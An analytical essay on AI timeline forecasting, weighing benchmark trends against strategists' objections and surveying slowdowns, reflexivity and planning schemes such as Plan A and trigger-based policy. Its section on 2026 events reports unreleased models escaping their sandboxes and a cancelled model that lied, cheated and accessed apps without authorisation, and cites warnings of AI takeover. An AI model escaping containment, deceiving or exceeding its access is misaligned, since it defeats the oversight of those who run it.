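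From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by 1.7 times, which meant that actual progress was five months ahead of the scenario. Under three months earlier, the chance of this had been less than 4% even in their most aggressive model. They now all expect what they call a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. A company has one when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team in the world without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

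Outsiders can't fully check the evidence that moved them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of what METR saw had several plausible interpretations. The five-month lead also depends on one measure at one company, whereas the August grade combined many measures. At the bottom of METR's range, much or all of that lead would disappear.

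### One surprise or many

Since 2021, most forecasters have underestimated AI. *AI 2027* is one exception, and Ryan Greenblatt is another. He wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that he had thought it plausible that 50% horizons would reach eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. But the large errors, on MATH and the olympiad, were all underestimates.

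These errors run in the same direction, which suggests a common cause. Many forecasters assumed that AI would keep improving at its past rate, but progress sped up. Greenblatt put the doubling time of horizons at about 210 days over the longer run, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. METR's latest figure is about 110. Epoch AI also found an acceleration, but mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so developers can train models on enormous numbers of problems. Much of the record may therefore reflect one development that most people failed to foresee. Missing it counts heavily against those forecasters, but it isn't equivalent to dozens of independent failures.

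A stable bias is easy to correct. If events that a panel gives a 10% chance consistently happen 30% of the time, readers can treat its 10% as 30%. A bias caused by a change in the rate of progress is much harder to correct, because nobody knows whether the rate will change again. In a year, a 27-hour time horizon would grow to about 90 hours at the old seven-month doubling time, about 270 hours at 3.6 months, and about 2,700 hours if the doubling time halved again.

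Revisions are another test of calibration. A forecaster who can predict the direction of the next revision should make it now, so a good forecaster's revisions should be about as likely to move the date earlier as later. Forecasts from researchers and the public have mostly moved earlier for several years, which suggests that these groups react too slowly to evidence. The AI Futures Project has revised its dates in both directions, which is a better sign, but shifts of several years within twelve months also show that its dates are only loosely constrained.

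### From test scores to AGI

Even a perfect record of predicting benchmark results wouldn't validate a date for AGI, because forecasters can only score predictions about measurable things, and AI companies train their models hardest on those. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's November tests that called for judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models did worse than people at assessing philosophical arguments.

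Work that passes an automatic check may still be poor. One of METR's *Notes* from March reports that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

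The writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found a much larger gap in data from inside OpenAI and Google. He used the models' scores on Epoch's index to estimate their 80% horizons on METR's tests. These estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI had found in its own research work, and 41 times as long as Google's. His figures imply real-work horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

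Messy work probably explains part of this gap, but an 80% horizon is also very sensitive to impossible tasks. If a fifth of the tasks in a company's records were impossible, a flawless system could complete at most 80% of them, however short they were. Naam discusses this objection and the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead of the two companies he studied.

A constant gap would only delay the forecasters' dates, by about a year and a half at the current pace, since a factor of 33 is about five doublings. METR has found similar exponential growth in other kinds of work, starting from different levels. A widening gap would be much more damaging. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did. Four months at one company is too little evidence to show this, but if the pattern lasts for another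 year, it will seriously undermine forecasts based on benchmark trends.

For now, the forecasters can fairly claim that AI's abilities on checkable tasks follow trends that help predict progress a year or two ahead, and that since 2021 people who expected fast progress have mostly been more accurate than people who didn't. They can also point out that everyone can see their mistakes because they published numbers. The sceptics can answer that none of this tests forecasts of when AGI will arrive, and that superforecasters, the people with the best forecasting records, gave a 2.3% chance to something that happened. But the same evidence is a problem for sceptics who, like Lindsay, give AGI almost no chance, because recent AI forecasters made their worst mistakes when they gave very low probabilities.

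## Do rivals, governments and the forecasts themselves change the outcome?

The strategists' most distinctive objection is that nobody can reliably predict a contest between opponents who anticipate each other, which is why Clausewitz compared war to wrestling. *Myth of the AI Oracle* (Brenner, 2026) applies the same idea to political forecasting in general. Brenner writes that carrying an umbrella won't stop the rain, but governments and companies react to one another's moves, so he expects political forecasts to stay less accurate than weather forecasts. The objection applies less to test scores, which depend mostly on what engineers can do. How much it matters for AI timelines depends on whether anyone is trying to stop AI from arriving.

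### Runners and wrestlers

Most of the companies and states competing over AI want it sooner, so their rivalry tends to speed up development rather than block it. Spectators at a major marathon often can't say who will win, but they can predict the winning time to within a few minutes. Similarly, a forecaster could be wrong about which company will reach the Automated Coder milestone first and still be right about the date.

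Having several competitors also makes the date less sensitive to any one company's bad luck. Suppose five labs each have a 50% chance of reaching a milestone by a certain year. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. If one lab goes bankrupt, that probability falls only to about 94%. But if all five rely on the same chip factory and succeed or fail together, the probability is just 50%. Real labs are somewhere in between, since they share suppliers, investors and many of their methods.

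Some people have treated rivalry as a reason to expect AI. According to Fisher and Severini, the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge argued in 1993 that the stakes were so high that people would stop at nothing to build superintelligent machines first. In *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay of 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI make the milder claim that commercial competition drives progress and that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems.

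Rivalry makes progress harder to measure. Sarma and colleagues consider how much AI speeds up AI research the most relevant early sign of sudden gains. Labs can best track this, but they may not want to share the figures with competitors or regulators. A government that believed its own programme was ahead might have even stronger reasons for secrecy.

### Who might push back

Governments can require tests before a company trains a larger model, deny a rival advanced chips or sabotage its data centres. Companies can also agree to restrain development. The effect on the arrival date depends on whether such a step causes a one-time delay or slows progress for as long as it lasts. On Kokotajlo's August figures, the Automated Coder was 21 months away, and the extra speed AI gave programmers was doubling every five months. If every lab stopped work for three months, the wait would grow to 24 months,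 while a permanent rule that stretched each doubling to ten months would extend it to 42.

Export controls can delay the growth of a country's computing power once or slow it for years. If a country's computing power for training AI grows fourfold a year, losing half of it once sets the country back six months. If controls also reduce growth to twofold a year, each later tenfold increase takes 3.3 years instead of 1.7. The country will look for ways around the controls, perhaps by smuggling chips or finding methods that need fewer of them, so a forecaster has to predict its response as well as the controls themselves. If the leading lab is in another country, even controls that work may barely change when the first Automated Coder appears.

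Sabotage is much closer to wrestling, because the attacker can choose the moment when the victim least expects it. Brenner cites Handel's paradox, which holds that the greater a risk is, the less likely it seems and the less risky it actually becomes. Defenders don't prepare for an attack they consider too reckless to happen, which makes it safer for the attacker. In 1941 senior American officers refused to run a war game about an attack on Pearl Harbor because they thought such an attack too improbable. A state that feared losing the AI race for good might launch a similar surprise strike on a rival's data centres, and no one could foresee it from a curve of past AI progress. But the state would probably have to do lasting damage to several labs to delay AI by much.

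### A forecast with a condition attached

Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project had not made clear whether its dates allowed for deliberate slowdowns. Its supplementary materials implied that they did, but the forecasters had given the question little thought, and some were explicitly assuming the opposite. They then decided to forecast only what would happen if progress ran as fast as technically feasible, which they thought would be more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns were. They also changed their model to estimate the effect of policies that reduce the computing power available for AI development.

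With this decision, the project concedes a good deal to the strategists, though its forecasters still claim they can forecast the technical part. The project no longer gives an overall date that allows for the possibility that governments and companies may choose to slow down, so a minister who reads its median as the most likely date has misunderstood it. Because interference would mostly cause delay, the project's dates should usually be earlier than an overall forecast by the same people.

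Sarma and colleagues make a good argument for asking how timelines would differ under different investment, strategic or diplomatic choices. They point out that a decision-maker who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a particular policy would change that chance. A forecast that assumes no slowdown covers one set of choices, and someone who wants an overall figure can add the others.

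Suppose, with invented numbers, that transformative AI has a 60% chance of arriving by 2030 without a slowdown and a 20% chance with one, and that the chance of a slowdown is 30%. The overall chance is:

0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48%

Every ten points added to the chance of a slowdown take only four points off the answer. Someone who thinks a slowdown 10% likely gets 56%, and someone who thinks it 60% likely gets 36%. A strategist could fairly object that nobody knows the chance of a slowdown, but any value for it gives an answer between 20% and 60%, provided the other two figures are right.

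The calculation also assumes that a slowdown is equally likely whether AI is advancing quickly or slowly. Suppose the technology would be ready by 2030 in 60 of 100 possible futures if nobody interfered, and that two-thirds of the slowdowns in those 60 would delay it past 2030. If slowdowns occur at random in 30 of the 100 futures, they affect 18 of the 60 and delay 12 past 2030, which leaves 48. But governments are more likely to act when AI is advancing fast enough to alarm them. If 27 of the 30 slowdowns fall in the 60 fast futures, they delay 18 past 2030 and leave only 42. The governments' reaction is a mild version of Clausewitz's reacting opponent, and a forecaster who estimates the technology and the politics separately will miss its effect.

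The condition also makes the forecast harder to score. Mearsheimer's warning about Europe was never tested because NATO did not dissolve, and the AI Futures Project could have the same problem. If no Automated Coder has appeared by 2032, its forecasters could blame any pause before then. They could guard against this by writing down in advance what counts as a slowdown and how much delay each kind would excuse. For example, a two-month pause at one lab should not excuse a forecast that is wrong by three years. They would also have to decide whether a shortage of money counts, since an investor's refusal to pay for a data centre is neither a technical obstacle nor a government action.

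### What the events of 2026 changed

OpenAI twice paused some of its own work in 2026. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment used for testing. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI also cited preliminary evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might be critically dangerous in cyberattacks. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the company paused training again in September after another escape.

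The companies did lose some work to these pauses. A Beijing business newspaper reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that OpenAI would not restart the training run involved in the September escape and would begin a new one. ChatGPT and other public services continued as usual. The newspaper also reported that Anthropic had paused non-essential training after escapes of its own and moved about 150 engineers to safety and reliability teams. Neither company has shown how much this set back its research.

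On 28 September OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, explains that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, but the company had to weigh this against unauthorized behaviour. OpenAI had been releasing models quickly, having launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

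OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but it cancelled that release and put out GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The decision changed what customers could use and when, but nobody has shown that it slowed research, since engineers had already built the cancelled model. The Automated Coder milestone depends on what a company can do with AI internally, so it could arrive on time even if the public had to wait for the product. The same is true of a request the American government made in June. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with officials approving access customer by customer.

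Agreed limits could do more, because they would slow all the competitors at once. In September Altman discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rival labs, though Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, thought agreement might be difficult. The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to pace frontier AI. Luo Yidan (2026), in *小螺号｜OpenAI呼吁“踩刹车”背后*, reports that Amodei proposed permanent outside oversight and compulsory checkpoints, and was open to discussing limits on training computation. Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed with him. Luo also pointed out that the people calling for a slowdown were those already leading the field, who might benefit if everyone kept their current positions.

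OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, then suggested measuring such limits by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A perplexity of 10 means that predicting the next word is, on average, as uncertain as choosing among ten equally likely words, so a lower figure is better. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed requiring labs to demonstrate adequate safeguards before each step up in capability.

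They argue that a lab that holds back alone loses ground to its competitors, but loses much less if all labs follow the same rule and each can check that the others do. But *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal does not specify the first threshold or what a lab must do to pass it. Labs have not yet adopted any such limit, so the proposal has not slowed AI development.

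Governments have so far done little that would directly slow development. The day after OpenAI shelved its model, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) describes in *What's In A Name?*. Six companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters (2026) reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The accord is unlikely to have slowed progress yet, because that deadline has not passed. An auditor could eventually cause delays by finding serious problems, but the accord might also make rapid development more acceptable to the public.

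The American and Chinese presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Donald Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*. The US Treasury secretary said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Even if both countries kept to that, it would not limit how quickly companies improved AI. There is no evidence that the talks have slowed development in either country.

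A fall in investment could have a larger effect, but it would take longer to show. An index of chip companies' shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. (2026) in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*. Yet during that fall the chip maker Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, double the figure of a year earlier, as Xinhua (2026) noted in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*. Companies are still buying chips with money they committed earlier. If cheaper shares and nervous lenders lead them to order fewer data centres, computing power will grow more slowly in later years, which would matter far more than a pause of a few weeks.

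METR's November measurements show no general slowdown either, with time horizons doubling about every 3.6 months. But nobody can observe how fast progress would have been without the pauses, and most of the decisions are too recent to have affected the models METR tested. The events of 2026 do not yet show that anyone has changed when the Automated Coder will arrive, although they show that companies and officials can change when a model is released.

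### Forecasts that people act on

A forecast can also change the future when people act on it, an effect known as reflexivity. The best-known example in technology is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year and predicted that this would continue for a decade. In 1975 he revised the rate to a doubling about every two years.

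By the 1990s chip makers were using the trend as a timetable. A new generation of chips needs new machines, chemicals and design software from many different companies, and none of these is much use until the others are ready. The industry published roadmaps so that each supplier would know what to deliver and when. A supplier that expected the others to be on time had a strong reason to be on time too, since it would lose customers if it was late. Moore's prediction held for as long as it did partly because thousands of engineers were working to meet it.

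Chipmakers also had to work harder and harder. Fisher and Severini cite an estimate that research productivity across the economy halves about every 13 years. At that rate, an industry would have to double its research effort every 13 years to keep improving at the same pace. Belief in a target can attract money for that research, but it can't remove physical limits. The chip industry stopped publishing its shared roadmap in 2016.

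AI forecasts may similarly help to bring about what they predict. Investors who expect rapid progress pay for data centres that help to produce it, while those who expect progress to stall may spend less and so help to cause a stall. A trend that depends on confidence can look steady for years and then break for reasons that have little to do with the technology.

Warnings can also prevent what they predict. Nuclear weapons spread to far fewer countries than Kennedy feared in 1963, perhaps partly because fears like his helped produce the Non-Proliferation Treaty five years later. According to Luo, Amodei warned in his September essay that groups of more powerful AI agents might take over the internet within six to twelve months. If labs improve their safeguards and no takeover happens, it will be hard to tell whether he was wrong or people listened to him. He could have made the warning easier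 to judge by giving one probability of a takeover if labs acted on it and another if they didn't.

Forecasts can also encourage a race. Fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first helped to persuade the United States to start its own programme, although Germany never came close to building one. Fisher and Severini argue that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors have come to believe that it is. This plausibly explains why companies and states spend so much, but it overstates belief's effect on the result. A technology also has to be possible, and alchemists never made gold despite their confidence and rich patrons.

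A public forecast can sometimes be accurate even though it affects the outcome. In 1954 Herbert Simon showed that a published election forecast could be correct even if it changed people's votes, provided the forecaster allowed for the reaction in advance. Suppose AGI has a 60% chance of arriving by some date if nobody publishes a forecast, and each ten percentage points in a published forecast lower that chance by three points because governments take more precautions. A published forecast of 60% would be too high, because it would lower the true chance to 42%. A forecast of 46% would be accurate, because it would lower the chance to about 46%.

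This works only if people react gradually. Suppose instead that a government would ban large training runs as soon as the published forecast reached 50%, and that the chance of AGI would be 10% with a ban and 60% without one. Any published figure below 50% would then be too low, and any figure of 50% or more would be too high, so no public forecast could be right. Real governments don't react so mechanically, and they have other sources of information. But in both examples the forecaster has to know how officials will respond, which is much harder to measure than the growth of computing power.

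### The date and what follows from it

The strategists' argument is therefore stronger against forecasts of how AI will affect politics and war than against forecasts of when a capability will arrive. A capability arrives as soon as one lab builds it, and most of the competitors are trying to build it. Its consequences also depend on how everyone else responds. If an American company built an Automated Coder, rival states could try to copy it, steal it, sabotage it or negotiate over its use, and each would choose partly by guessing how Washington would respond. Even with only three options each, five governments could respond in 243 combinations. Armies would also develop countermeasures, as Weisiger expects.

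Knowing what a technology can do is often little help in predicting how an opponent will use it. Brenner recalls that in 1962 CIA analysts wrongly concluded that the Soviet Union had not placed offensive missiles in Cuba. They reasoned that it had never done anything like that before. The analysts misjudged what Soviet leaders were willing to risk, and better estimates of the missiles' range would not have corrected that mistake.

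Brenner goes too far when he calls the future "not amenable to probabilistic quantification", especially since he expects warnings to remain probabilistic. The tournaments showed that forecasters can give useful odds on what governments will do over the next few months. But nobody has shown comparable skill at predicting how several powerful states would respond over years to a technology none of them has faced before.

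The date is also likely to become harder to separate from politics as AI improves. In 2021, people forecasting scores on the MATH benchmark could ignore governments, because no government had much reason to stop a program from solving school mathematics problems. By June 2026, American officials wanted to decide which customers could use OpenAI's next model. A forecaster looking five years ahead now has to predict such decisions as well as the technology.

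## How each side would plan for transformative AI

Officials have to set budgets, hire staff and order equipment whether or not they believe any forecast about AI. Strategists advise them to choose plans that will still work if their expectations prove wrong, while forecasters advise them to spend according to how likely each outcome is. The two sides often recommend the same cheap first steps, but they can disagree sharply about measures that are expensive or take years to prepare.

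### Plans that tolerate mistakes

Gray responded to uncertainty with prudence, by which he meant thinking hard about the consequences if a choice turned out badly. He assumed that every defence plan would contain errors, so planners should try to get the biggest decisions roughly right and leave enough slack to survive smaller mistakes. An army that can do many jobs fairly well fits this advice better than one that does a single job superbly, because nobody knows which job it will have to do.

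Porter wanted governments to insure themselves against the failure of their assumptions, much as a homeowner buys fire insurance without predicting a fire. The ministry that orders equipment to last until 2060 could write down its assumption that transformative AI won't arrive before then, work out what would happen if it arrived in 2035, and pay for something that would limit the damage, such as a team able to test advanced models. But a ministry can't insure against everything, so it still has to judge which of its assumptions are most likely to fail.

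In *Driving in the Dark*, Danzig applied this attitude to buying military equipment. The Pentagon at the time took years to decide on a major purchase and decades to go from first idea to mass production, while private companies seldom spent more than two or three years developing a product. He argued that long deliberation helps when needs are stable, but makes a buyer fall behind when they change unpredictably. He wanted the Pentagon to deliver equipment sooner, so that planners would not have to predict as far ahead, and to leave choices such as software until late in the process. He also recommended factories that can switch products, equipment that can take on new jobs, more equipment with a short working life, and competition between different designs.

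A military vaccine research programme shows how this can work. Its scientists prepared general-purpose biological "scaffolds" before they knew which disease they would face, and could then make a million doses against an unfamiliar virus within 16 weeks. An AI testing centre could similarly employ people who can devise a new test in weeks. If it tested only for a fixed list of dangers, it could miss new ones. Danzig made the same criticism of detectors for biological attacks, because they look for a few known germs while attackers can create new ones.

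Flexibility costs money. Suppose an adaptable vehicle costs 20% more than a specialized one, and a government has to buy its whole fleet again if the specialized vehicles prove unsuitable. The adaptable vehicle is the better buy only if the chance of having to replace the fleet is above 20%. Danzig thinks long-range predictions usually fail, so he would easily choose the adaptable vehicle, but his choice still depends on a rough probability.

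Danzig's account of the Iraq war also shows that a lack of foresight isn't always the problem. Between the summer of 2005 and the spring of 2008, roadside bombs caused 50 to 80% of American deaths there. All the main types of bomb had appeared by 2004 or 2005, yet the Pentagon did not act on a request for mine-resistant vehicles until late 2007. A study that Danzig cites blames resistance inside the armed services, partly because their leaders hoped such wars would soon be over, so the delay depended partly on a bad forecast. Danzig wanted a second, faster purchasing system that the defense secretary could use in an emergency.

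### Spending according to the odds

A forecaster would start from the umbrella rule, which is to prepare when the chance of the event exceeds the cost of preparing divided by the loss that preparing would prevent. In an invented example, an unprepared country loses 50 if transformative AI arrives within ten years. One measure costs 1 and cuts that loss by a fifth, saving 10, so it is worth taking if the chance of arrival is above 10%. A second measure saves the same amount but costs 4, so it is worth taking only if the chance is above 40%.

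| Estimated chance of arrival | Expected gain from the measure costing 1 | Expected gain from the measure costing 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | −0.8 | −3.8 |
| 15% | +0.5 | −2.5 |
| 60% | +5 | +2 |

The person who says 15% and the person who says 60% should both buy the cheap measure, even though their estimates differ by a factor of four. Only the person who says 2% should refuse it. If the measure is expensive, the person who says 15% should refuse it too. A disagreement about timelines therefore affects a decision only when the threshold for acting lies between the competing estimates.

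The same numbers can be used to calculate the value of better forecasting. An official who finds 15% and 60% equally believable will act on the average, 37.5%, and turn down the expensive measure. If research could establish which estimate was right, the official would have an even chance of learning that it was 60%, buying the measure and gaining 2. The research would therefore be worth up to 1, as much as the cheap measure costs. It would be worth nothing for the decision about the cheap measure, which the official should buy at either estimate.

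A planner in Gray's tradition might avoid probabilities and choose whichever action would cause less regret. Buying the expensive measure needlessly wastes 4. Failing to buy it when AI does arrive loses 6, the 10 it would have saved minus its price, so the planner should buy. But with only two possible outcomes, this rule always leads to the same choice as assuming a 50% chance of each. A sceptic who follows it spends as if transformative AI within ten years were as likely as not, which few sceptics believe.

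The result also depends on whether preparation works. If it has only a 50% chance of working, the expected saving falls to 5 and the thresholds double, to 20% and 80%. The person who says 15% should then refuse even the cheap measure, and the person who says 60% should refuse the expensive one. Experts on civil defence or computer security may know more than AI forecasters about how likely preparation is to work.

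Forecasters can estimate the effect of a measure by asking conditional questions in pairs. For example, they can ask how likely a major AI-assisted cyberattack is by 2030 if the government funds a testing centre, and how likely it is if the government doesn't. The difference between the two probabilities is the benefit they expect from the centre. But the government will either fund the centre or not, so nobody can score both forecasts.

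### The forecasters' Plan A

The most ambitious plan from the forecasters' side is *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. Like *AI 2027*, it is a scenario, but the group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without intervention, but the American and Chinese governments agree to delay it until 2040.

Kokotajlo set out the plan's four principles in an 80,000 Hours Podcast interview, which Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarize. Governments should buy time by preventing an explosion in the speed of AI research. Companies should publish how they train their models, so that outsiders can check for dangerous practices and see what values the models have. Other companies and countries should be able to catch up. Lastly, progress should be reversible. If the agreement collapsed after years of chip production, a new race would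 start with perhaps ten or a hundred times as much computing power, so Kokotajlo wants the two countries to destroy any data centres they have built since the deal.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains how the two governments would check on each other. Its author, Scott Alexander, wrote some of the scenario. The governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace existing ones through customer records and electricity use, and move them into data centres that both sides audit. The planners think the governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. They assume each government would hide the rest and use them for the most dangerous project it can manage, and calculate that such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive lead. Meanwhile, the two countries would raise a shared limit on AI's abilities, pause in the mid-2030s at the level of the best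 human experts, and use those systems to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

A permanent pause, called Plan S, would avoid superintelligence altogether. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* rejects this option because the pause would probably fall apart within years or decades, and because a longer pause gives a secret project more time. Alexander points to arms control, where Russia suspended the New START nuclear treaty in 2023 before it expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

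The plan anticipates cheating by rivals and prepares for its own agreement to fail, which is close to what Porter recommends. It is much less cautious about the United States, which it assumes will make only good decisions. Freedman counted the choices of our own governments among the things that make the future hard to predict. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that a frightened government might take over the AI companies, a possibility the reader could not find in the scenario. It's also hard to see why a government that had just lost trust in its rival would destroy its own newest data centres unless the rival could force it to.

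The authors put the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5 to 20%. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. Rodriguez and Cox report that he thinks AI systems would more likely than not turn on people under current conditions. If that means a 55% chance of catastrophe without the plan, then raising the plan's chance from 10% to 15% would reduce the overall risk by two percentage points. The size of that benefit depends mostly on his estimate of the danger, so someone who accepted his dates but thought advanced AI would be easy to control could reasonably reject the whole plan.

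The plan's equipment for checking data centres would cost less than $10 billion at first and add between 0.1% and 1% to the price of each new data centre. Its limit on AI's abilities could cost far more in lost growth, and could also delay new medicines. Someone who thinks there is a 15% chance of transformative AI by the mid-2030s could sensibly pay to develop the equipment now and decide on the limit later.

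### Triggers and scenarios

Sarma and colleagues try to combine the two approaches by tying each policy to the kind of evidence that matters for it. Security measures should respond to what AI has been shown to do, even before a model goes on sale, because a system that can help design a dangerous germ is a threat as soon as it exists. Support for research should continue whatever the forecasts, since stopping and starting it is expensive. Help for workers can wait for signs of job losses, although governments need years to pass the necessary laws and set up retraining schemes.

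They suggest some triggers for reassessing plans, such as AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks without help, or the automation of more than half of AI research. The first may be close. METR's longest time horizon in November was 27 hours, and at the current pace it would reach 80 hours, or two working weeks, in under six months. But that horizon is measured at a 50% success rate, and officials might want AI to be more reliable before they count the trigger as met.

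Sarma and colleagues don't want triggers to set off automatic responses. AI has already passed professional exams and beaten tests that were supposed to challenge it for years, and no single milestone led to a dramatic policy change. Thresholds are hard to choose in advance, and people argue about what they mean. This caution is sensible, but the mine-resistant vehicles show what can happen when officials have clear evidence and no obligation to act on it. A government could commit to deciding within, say, 60 days of a trigger without settling beforehand what it will decide.

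Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* responds to an open letter in which AI company employees asked governments to "pace" frontier development. The post recommends preparing now and defining thresholds at which automated AI research would probably pose severe risks. If research passed a threshold, the government would give companies incentives to change course. The recommendations also account for the risk that a public backlash could produce badly designed measures, such as broad bans on data centres.

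Other proposals start from the futures a country would find hardest to handle. In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) point out that the September 11 attacks, the Arab uprisings and Russia's invasion of Ukraine each overturned an American president's priorities. Officials had seen many of the underlying trends but had not planned for the most difficult forms they might take. Chorev and Predd therefore want leaders, whatever they think of AI's prospects, to be ready for it to disrupt their plans this decade, perhaps within the current presidential term.

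Officials who plan for the worst case can reach opposite plans. One who most fears a Chinese lead will want to speed up AI development, while one who most fears losing control of AI will want to slow it down. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, look for measures that would help in both cases. In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means surviving it and still being able to respond. During the Cold War, submarines that could survive a first strike made such a strike less tempting. Frelinger and Mueller would similarly make the American AI industry harder to disable and develop defences against weapons that use AI. They would neither try to win a race to AGI nor restrict progress towards it. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, also makes resilience central to national AI strategy.

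A rideout strategy requires less forecasting than Plan A because it doesn't depend on a date or on China's agreement, but it probably offers less protection if Kokotajlo is right about the danger. A country can make its power grid and data centres hard to attack and still have no defence against AI systems that its own companies have lost control of.

### Eight possible worlds

Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, who used to build AI systems for the government, published the best-known scenario framework in *Foreign Affairs*. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks three questions. Will AI progress towards superintelligence, or level off for a long time with uneven abilities? Will breakthroughs be easy or hard for rivals to copy? Is China racing for the most advanced systems or concentrating on spreading existing ones? Two answers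 to each question give eight possible worlds.

The right policy differs a great deal among the eight worlds. If superintelligence is possible, copying is hard and China is racing, the United States might consider a new Manhattan Project. If AI progress levels off and copying is easy, secrecy achieves little, and the United States might do better to spread safe versions of its systems abroad quickly. Strict export controls on chips make sense in the first case but could backfire in some versions of the second. Computing power, energy, scientific talent and work on managing risks are useful in most of the eight worlds.

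Sullivan and Feldman would have officials choose the world they think most likely, test each policy against it, and then hedge against the most dangerous worlds. Hedging matters because if an official is 60% sure of each of the three answers, and the answers are independent, the most likely world has only a 22% chance of being the real one. Sullivan and Feldman recognize that the answers aren't independent, since China would probably start racing if superintelligence looked close. But an official could easily be fairly confident about every question and still be wrong about the world as a whole.

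They also want intelligence agencies to watch for movement between the worlds and update the odds, so they do rely on forecasting. But the framework has no dates. A world in which AI levels off until 2045 and then advances to superintelligence would move from one half of the diagram to the other after twenty years. An official deciding between a three-year and a fifteen-year project would need to add timelines to the framework.

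Danzig approved of planning with several scenarios but thought it would not prevent surprises. He quotes RAND analysts who admitted that any small set of scenarios is arbitrary and that the way people sort scenarios can bias their conclusions. Those analysts used software to generate thousands or even millions of scenarios. They are therefore less likely to overlook an important case, but they still need a way to decide which cases deserve money.

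### How much warning a trigger must give

Waiting for a trigger still requires some forecasting, because the trigger must leave enough time to prepare. If preparation takes *L* months and the relevant ability doubles every *D* months, the ability will grow by a factor of 2^(*L*/*D*) before preparation is finished.

Suppose preparation takes 24 months and the ability doubles every 3.6 months, which is METR's latest figure for time horizons. The ability would double 6.7 times during preparation, a roughly hundredfold increase. The trigger must therefore be set at about a hundredth of the dangerous level. The table shows how this changes with other assumptions.

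| Time needed to prepare | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 1.8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 55% | 32% | 10% |
| 12 months | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| 24 months | 9% | 1% | 0.01% |

*Share of the dangerous level at which the trigger must fire.*

If the dangerous level were a time horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours, the trigger would have to be 20 hours. METR's 27-hour measurement is already past that. At the present rate, AI would reach 2,000 hours in about 22 months, two months before the preparations would be complete.

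An official who chooses a trigger is therefore forecasting, because the choice depends on how fast the ability will grow, at what level it becomes dangerous, and how soon anyone outside the lab will know. If a lab has a model for four months before outsiders can test it, the 24 months of preparation require 28 months of warning, so the trigger has to fire at about 0.5% of the dangerous level. If doublings speed up, as Kokotajlo expects, it has to fire at an even lower level.

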